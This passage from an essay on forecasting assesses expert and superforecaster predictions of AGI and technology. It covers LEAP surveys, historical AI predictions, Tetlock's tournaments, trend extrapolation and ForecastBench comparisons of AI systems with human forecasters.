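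Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, with a year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which they gave only 80%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers need not combine so neatly.)

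LEAP's definition of AGI is in several ways easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost more than a person. Yet the AI Impacts respondents, who answered more than a year earlier, expected HLMI sooner, by 2042. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's extra requirements that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it, or from AI Impacts' instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Still, two large groups of well-qualified people gave dates that are hard to reconcile, so a strong publication record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

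Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group in this wave, as they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. On METR's time horizon measure, their median date for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from that result requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take under ten months even if each doubling took seven months. The experts' date implies that they either expected progress on this measure to slow sharply or doubted the benchmark's trend.

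LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show who changes their mind. In 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which closed about half of the gap between the groups. Readiness to update is usually a good sign in a forecaster, but the superforecasters may have moved more because they started further from the truth or because they followed the experts.

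### Separating economics from AI

Economists in LEAP have to forecast AI and its effects together. A 2026 study of AI's economic effects separated the two more carefully. It collected forecasts of economic growth, productivity, workforce participation and wealth inequality under different assumptions about how fast AI improves.

Asking economists separately how likely rapid AI progress is and how much growth they expect with and without it shows where they disagree. For example, two hypothetical economists might both expect growth of 6% a year with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 2.4%. Another two might both give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 6% growth with it and the other only 3%. Their overall forecasts are the same as the first pair's, so a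 survey that asked only for expected growth could not distinguish the two disagreements. An economist's training is good evidence that they can judge how rapid AI progress would affect growth, but very little evidence that they can judge how likely it is.

The organisers recruited three kinds of economist: people who had published on the economics of AI, people who had published on growth or technological change, and well-known figures, including Nobel laureates. All needed a doctorate and a job as an economist, along with a minimum number of citations or a post at a highly ranked institution. These are demanding standards for knowledge of economics, but only the superforecasters had to have a forecasting record.

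The groups outside economics were small. The organisers sent more than 2,200 invitations to people in the AI industry, counted before removing duplicates, and 27 people took part. They invited about 600 policy specialists, of whom 24 took part. Because only around 1% of the invited industry staff took part, it would be unwise to treat their average as the view of the industry.

### What agreement between professions is worth

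LEAP's economists, computer scientists and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so for anyone choosing an adviser on these questions, the adviser's profession matters less than many people assume. If the professions disagreed widely, a government would first have to decide which one to believe, and nobody has a good way of doing that.

The fact that four disciplines separately reached the same forecast does not show that it is probably right. As Goldman's argument about experts implies, agreement adds evidence only to the extent that people would have been less likely to agree if they were wrong. LEAP's experts read much of the same news about AI, and economists who find the subject uninteresting or absurd are less likely to join a panel about it. The members also saw the same background figures. When the institute asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by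 2030, it told respondents that the current share was 2%. A revised version of the source later put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 2% figure lowered people's forecasts, it did so in all four professions.

As a group, the panel's experts disagree with the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert expected only 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario, the one closest to those predictions, best describes the world. The institute originally presented this figure as a 23% chance of the scenario, and a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records the correction. The survey can't show whether the leaders' private information or their financial interest explains the gap. The answers of LEAP's industry group don't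 show this either, since only about a quarter of its members work for the five leading companies.

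## How old predictions about technology and AI turned out

Most of LEAP's questions will take years to resolve, but people have made long-range predictions about technology for more than a century, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Several researchers have checked how often such predictions came true, and some have asked whether experts did better than other people.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

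In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 indicated when machines would match human thinking, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below or well above human level, because the two kinds were about equally common.

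Sceptics sometimes joke that AI is always about 20 years away, which is soon enough to matter but too far off for the forecaster to be embarrassed if it doesn't arrive. There is some truth in this, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. But a date that keeps receding isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the date by which it is 50% likely to have arrived 20 years ahead. However, their estimate of the annual chance should fall slowly over decades of failure, as it does in Davidson's priors, and it would be a mistake to keep it at 3.4%.

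Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. This gives little support to the theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but it rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions. That column marked 62 predictions as relying on "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala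 agree that the finding was a mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them, and the two middle columns below show the results. The medians come from the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts' re-examination of the same collection.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
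| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing ones, for a total of 65. Under Armstrong's rules for recording dates, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year in which each person implied that AI would more likely than not exist. Cleaning the data left the overall median at 2030, but the new way of recording dates moved it to 2037.

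The groups clearly differ, although the medians for futurists and others are each based on six predictions. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more or, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests, because optimists are more likely to enter the field.

Only the oldest predictions can be checked so far. Among predictions made before 2000, the median predicted arrival year for AI was 1988 in seven by AI researchers and 2031 in eight by futurists. The researchers mostly wrote earlier, which explains at least part of the gap, but they still predicted AI decades too soon despite their knowledge of the field.

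Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 failed predictions with the rest and found that both groups had similar time horizons. They took this as a sign that newer predictions may suffer from the same biases. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its horizon was less than 42 years, so the failed group was bound to include few long-range predictions. The similarity is therefore weak evidence against newer predictions.

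### How much hype there really was

Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) tests the common argument that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, so we should expect AI later than they now predict. Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that people commonly exaggerate how much there was.

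Some old predictions about AI were as wrong as their reputation suggests. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

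Other old predictions look better in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face customer service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", for example. By 1977 their colleague John McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years.

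In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was certainly wrong, and by most definitions the second was too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that these respondents were no more optimistic than those in modern surveys, and more pessimistic than the people who made the famous early predictions. A government would have got better advice in 1972 by polling the profession than by listening to its best-known members.

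Most AI researchers had become more cautious by the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks, rather than human-level AI. Researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against excessive expectations. So the claim that AI researchers always predict AI too early fits the 1960s but not the later decades. In the AI Impacts surveys since 2016, the predicted dates have kept getting earlier, which suggests that researchers have been predicting AI too late.

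Muehlhauser cautions against reading much into the collection of 65 predictions. Five came from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser's own review also warrants some caution because, according to Karnofsky, nobody outside Open Philanthropy reviewed it.

### Hit rates for technology in general

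Forecasts about other technologies provide larger samples with known outcomes. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts graded these predictions. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects forecasts for 2020 from five American works on future warfare and summarises earlier studies, including one by Fye and colleagues. Armstrong later recruited 34 volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

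| Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | An average grade of at least "Okay" from eight judges | About 45% |
| 18 predictions about mental health care, from 1981 for 2011 | The prediction was right at the end date | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues' technology forecasts, at least 11 years ahead | The event came close to the predicted year | 14% |
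| 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | Graders scored each from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true) | 76% on average |
| Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019 | Volunteers called it "true" or "weakly true" | 24% |

Different scoring rules account for much of the spread. Kott and Perconti counted a predicted technology as a hit if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army used it. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, that means between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A technology that appeared in 2005 would therefore be a hit for Kott and Perconti but a miss for Fye and colleagues.

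The scoring method can also change the result within a study. Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts score 76% on the average grade, 81% if forecasts that were at least half true count as hits, and 89% if pointing to a promising line of research is enough. Albright's rule is strict by comparison. If six judges thought an innovation had arrived and graded it 2 ("Okay"), but two graded it 3 ("Not Yet"), the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail.

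Even under identical rules, a hit rate means little without the probabilities behind it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the claims that the innovations on their main list were very likely. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have given more than 83% to those on the main list.

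Suppose they gave each of the 100 innovations 90% and 45 of them happened. Their Brier score would be

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45,

much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If they had said 45% each time, the same list with the same outcomes would have scored about 0.248. And if informed people in 1967 had given the innovations only a 10% chance, a list of which 45% came true would have been an extraordinary achievement. Nobody polled them, so there is no baseline. Kott and Perconti made such a calculation impossible for their own sample by rewriting statements like "it is possible, if research succeeds" as flat predictions.

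They also declined to compare the five sources, partly because one was a novel and another discussed its uncertainties at length. Their list includes a forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on a gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have them. At most one of these can be right, so the pooled 76% is little help in deciding whom to believe.

The oldest study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), bears most directly on expertise. It compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. People also predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of transformative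 AI, since it is defined by its effects.

### Fitted trends as rivals to experts

Some subjects were much easier to forecast than others. Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Their own military forecasts scored 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Albright's explanation is that computing had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

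If that is why the forecasts succeeded, a formula might do as well as an expert. The two best-known candidates are generalised versions of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles:

Moore: cost = a × e^(−mt)  Wright: cost = b × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total amount produced so far, and the other letters are constants fitted to past data. If production grows exponentially, so that x is proportional to e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost ∝ e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with m = wg, so the two laws give the same forecast.

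Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions when the growth of production speeds up or slows down. Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production, and total production has doubled every two years. Both laws predict that in ten years the product will cost 0.8⁵, or about a third, of today's price. If total production starts doubling every year, Wright's law predicts 0.8¹⁰, or about a tenth, while Moore's law still predicts a third.

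In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, forecast costs for the following years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law came close because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially. Farmer and François Lafond later extended Moore's law to state the uncertainty in its forecasts, which most futurists had not done for theirs. Their version gives a probability for each possible future cost, based on how far such forecasts had missed in the past.

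In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts by energy experts with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws. They checked the cost ranges experts had given in earlier years for six technologies, and the ranges the formulas produced from past data, against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central estimates were closer. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, but the experts were also overconfident. Simple trend extrapolation also beat individual forecasters in the XPT.

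This is the strongest evidence against relying on experts' intuition when a good data series exists. It probably overstates the formulas' accuracy somewhat, because long records of cost and production exist mainly for technologies that succeeded enough to stay in production. Extrapolation also requires a quantity to extrapolate. The collection of AI predictions contains only three from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that such predictions assume AI needs only "grind", meaning steady work and money, and no new insight. The fitted trend can estimate when that much computing power will be available, but someone still has to judge whether it will be enough for AI.

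### Wording, fame and hindsight

Retrospective grading has weaknesses that larger samples won't fix. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn over the eyes and lifelike enough that users could mistake the caller for someone in the room. A grader can treat this as one prediction or several. If predictions like this each contain three independent claims with an 80% chance of being right, grading the claims separately gives a hit rate of about 80%, while requiring all three to be right gives about 51%. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, which graded his predictions for 2009, also asked whether a statement that "X is Y" means always, usually or at least once. Kurzweil graded the 2009 set himself and counted 78% as entirely correct.

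Many of his errors for 2019 also came from expecting virtual reality to advance much faster than it did. His 105 predictions therefore provide far less evidence than 105 independent ones would.

Fame distorts the samples too. The hit rate will be too high if researchers grade people remembered for being right, and too low if they grade notorious blunders. Karnofsky tried to avoid this by asking the consultancy Arb Research to grade non-fiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that they thought seriously about the future but did not become famous for being right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The blogger Dan Luu graded other futurists much more harshly, giving the physicist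 Michio Kaku a score of 3% and calling John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Karnofsky adds that the science-fiction writers forecast far more casually than people who now use surveys and models to forecast transformative AI. If so, their record is a poor guide to today's forecasters.

People who volunteer a date for AI are not typical of their profession. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Hit rates also leave out developments that forecasters failed to predict. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that the internet spread through American manufacturing in the 1990s much faster than forecasters expected. Kott and Perconti consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes, but they did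 not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee.

Finally, graders know what happened, which makes it hard to judge how good an argument was at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus impressed Muehlhauser more than any other early critic. His 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* attacked the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers hardly answered him and often misrepresented him when they did. By Goldman's standards, an outsider who followed the exchange had grounds to side with Dreyfus. But Muehlhauser admits he can't know what he would have thought of the report in 1965. He might have assumed the experts had good reasons to ignore it, or he might never have read it, because a philosopher criticising prestigious computer scientists would not have sounded promising.

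## Forecasting tournaments on world events

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers write precise questions in advance, collect probabilities from everyone and score every answer by the same rule. This means that graders don't have to guess what the forecasters meant or how sure they were, as they do with old predictions. The largest tournaments have been about politics and economics, so their results are only weak evidence about who would forecast AI well.

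### Experts against simple rules

Philip Tetlock, whose work on long-term politics Kahneman and Klein cited, started his research during the Cold War after hearing renowned experts make authoritative predictions that contradicted one another. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over 20 years. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties.

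In a typical question, according to Jason Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Each prediction therefore consisted of three probabilities, which is why some accounts of the project mention 82,361 forecasts and others about 28,000.

*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Simple rules that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did best.

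The comparison with the chimpanzee is a little unfair. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Tetlock was harder on experts than they deserved. How far anyone can beat random guessing depends on the questions. If we score forecasts of three outcomes by adding up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, a chimpanzee that gives each outcome a third always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. If the true probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, a forecaster who knows them exactly will average 0.625, which is hardly better. If they are 90%, 5% and 5%, the same forecaster will average 0.185. Experts who score about the same as the chimpanzee on hard questions might still know a lot. But this doesn't explain why they lost to the simple rules, which were tested on the same questions.

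Some experts forecast better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought rather than in their qualifications, politics or access to secret information. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs and the better group foxes, after a line of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and methods, changed their minds more readily and said "however" more often than "moreover". Hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes beat chance and sometimes the simple rules too, though not by much.

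A forecaster who derives every date from the growth of computing power, or from the history of AI hype, is reasoning like a hedgehog, which is a reason for some suspicion. However, hedgehogs and foxes overlapped in accuracy, so thinking style is a weak basis for choosing between two particular people. Foxes also did well mostly by being less confident, and being suitably unsure about when transformative AI will arrive is useful but doesn't narrow down the date.

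### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast most accurately. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the teams answered hundreds of questions over four years, generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could do well by predicting the obvious.

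Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Compromising improves forecasting* reports that it had about 1,600 participants in the first two years. The team assigned volunteers to different working conditions to compare their effects. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping the best performers together all improved accuracy.

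Tetlock and Gardner give the sizes of these effects in *Superforecasting* (2015). A tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% for the rest of the year. Forecasters in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. It takes hundreds of questions to establish a gap of that size between two individuals, but the project could detect it because many people in each condition answered the same questions.

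Combining forecasts also helped. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens. The squared gaps between their forecasts and the outcome are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Averaging the forecasts first gives 70%, with a squared gap of 0.09. By this measure, the combined forecast can never score worse than its members do on average.

The project's algorithms also gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. Moving the average makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because someone with all of it would be more confident than any of them. It would be a mistake if they had all read the same report, as AI forecasters often have. Atanasov (2023) notes more recent work in which the forecasters' skill may have mattered more than the method of combining their forecasts.

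The superforecasters were the top 2% of the first year's participants. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that the group stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions on many topics. We would expect the group to do less well the next year, since some of its members must have been lucky in the first. Mellers and colleagues attribute its continued accuracy to a mixture of ability, practised skill, motivation and a better working environment.

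Superforecasters' environment may have contributed a great deal to their accuracy. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the correlation between a person's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters were still in the top 2% a year later. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% would stay there. The elite teams probably account for some of the difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* mentions that members of these teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. Superforecaster status therefore reflects both a person's talent and their teammates' influence, so a superforecaster working alone might do less well.

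### Do generalists beat specialists?

People often cite the project as proof that skilled generalists beat domain experts. The best-known version of the claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. In 2022 Arb Research, the consultancy that graded the science-fiction writers' predictions, reviewed the evidence in *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* and found it weaker than is commonly believed.

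The 30% figure compares the project's best algorithm for combining forecasts with a prediction market in which the analysts traded. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. When the project's own forecasters used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the gap may therefore have come from the algorithm.

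Selection also complicates the comparison, because the project chose superforecasters for their accuracy and nobody chose the analysts that way. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the group's mean. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, they should still average about 1.6 standard deviations above it the following year. An intelligence agency that ranked its own analysts by accuracy and kept the top 2% could expect a similar gain.

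Superforecasters knew a lot about politics and read the news closely, though politics wasn't their job. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers 2015) reports that the best forecasters scored higher on tests of both intelligence and political knowledge. A superforecaster who starts work on AI without knowing how models are trained lacks the advantage of subject knowledge that the original superforecasters had.

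*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that experts were more accurate than the general public, though both groups were overconfident. Its discussion also notes that a group of practised non-experts on the forecasting site Metaculus appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several forecasts. We would expect both results if knowledge and forecasting practice each help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 resolved questions from the tournament (XPT), which covered several kinds of risk.

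The evidence for choosing forecasters by their scores is much stronger than the evidence for choosing people from outside the field. The most promising candidate would be a domain expert also selected for accuracy, but these comparisons tested almost no one like that.

### From months to decades

The tournaments' questions mostly resolved within a year, but forecasts of transformative AI often look decades ahead. According to Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

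We could read this as a fivefold advantage, in which case a superforecaster looking 25 years ahead should do as well as an ordinary forecaster looking five years ahead, or as an advantage of 240 days, which would be worth almost nothing over 25 years. We can't tell from the tournament data which reading is right. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also doubts that short-term skill carries over, writing in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that excellent forecasters are "an imperfect fit for long-term questions".

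Muehlhauser looked for direct evidence on long-range forecasting by reviewing past forecasting exercises with horizons of at least ten years (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). He found it hard to learn much from them, largely because, like other old technology forecasts, they were vaguely worded and lacked probabilities and baselines. The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. He concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether long-range forecasting works.

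Tetlock and colleagues (2023) reported better data in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists for the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. By the time of the study, the longest deadlines had passed or nearly passed. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster over longer time spans for borders, where expertise gave no advantage at short range.

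This is some of the best evidence that specialist knowledge can still help with forecasts over decades. But the researchers chose things that change slowly. If a border has a 1% chance of moving each year, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, and a forecaster who knows the base rate is unlikely to be far off. AI changes fast, and transformative AI has no base rate. The division by topic is more useful for judging AI forecasts than the long horizon. Nuclear programmes need particular materials, facilities and skills, which a specialist can assess, and parts of AI development are similar. How governments and the public will react to AI looks more like the question about borders.

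### How ForecastBench compares people with AI systems

AI systems have become serious competitors in this kind of forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, where people and AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI points out that the answers therefore can't be in a system's training data.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Forecasters usually see the market's current probability for these.

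The institute asked superforecasters for their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price itself. A blogger's re-analysis, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, sets out the calculation for the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on them and the market price scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters were 0.0173 better than the market. The institute then adds the market's average score over all rounds, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50:

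100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

By the same calculation, the best AI system on market questions, from the company Cassi, scored 76.6.

In early 2026, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that superforecasters led the best systems by 0.017 on the Brier score. It extended the trend and projected that the systems would draw level that November. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives later median dates, from a LEAP survey, for when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

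The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to move ahead of them on market questions. Parity falls short of a clear win, but simple extrapolation again did better than most of the people.

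"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than it may sound. The institute's test of Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were quite compatible with equal accuracy, but also with some difference. On market questions, Cassi's estimated lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047. Dominus gives a 95% interval for each one's advantage over the market, and these intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the lead. The true difference could be anything from the superforecasters being 0.02 better to Cassi being 0.03 better. A gap of 0.02 is about as large as the one the AI systems supposedly closed. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

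### The objections from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament project, sells forecasts by superforecasters. It has an obvious interest in the dispute, but some of its objections are sound. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Given how much teams helped in the original project, the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the company adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even its basic service uses at least 16.

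Good Judgment also objects to the types of question used. Dataset questions suit machines, which can quickly look up long records and calculate base rates. Market questions are supposed to need more judgement, but they include some that past records also help answer, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new situations with little data. Forecasting transformative AI involves both new situations and questions that can be answered using long records.

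Small samples are another concern. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which includes only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did. Good Judgment called the earlier result noise. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which somewhat weakens this objection. But the institute tests many systems, so a few will look better than they are by luck.

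Finally, AI systems may be copying the market prices they are given. The institute had found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus checked all 527 entries with enough resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price provided, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The institute's own test models, which can't search the news, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

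The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that the current price was "about right". Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing an advantage of their own. Both pass a test that treats each as the only entry, which is defensible because other people had singled them out beforehand. For transformative AI, the low scores without a market price are the most worrying result, because no market on that subject has a track record that would make its prices safe to copy.

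Good Judgment cites interest-rate decisions as a case where superforecasters do better than someone copying market prices. In September 2025, its superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the Federal Reserve would cut rates, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the benefit of the higher forecast was small, and one correct forecast can't show that such confidence was wise. Under the log score, forecasting 100% instead of 92% gains only 0.08 if the cut happens and incurs an infinite penalty if it doesn't.

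### Contests against current human forecasters

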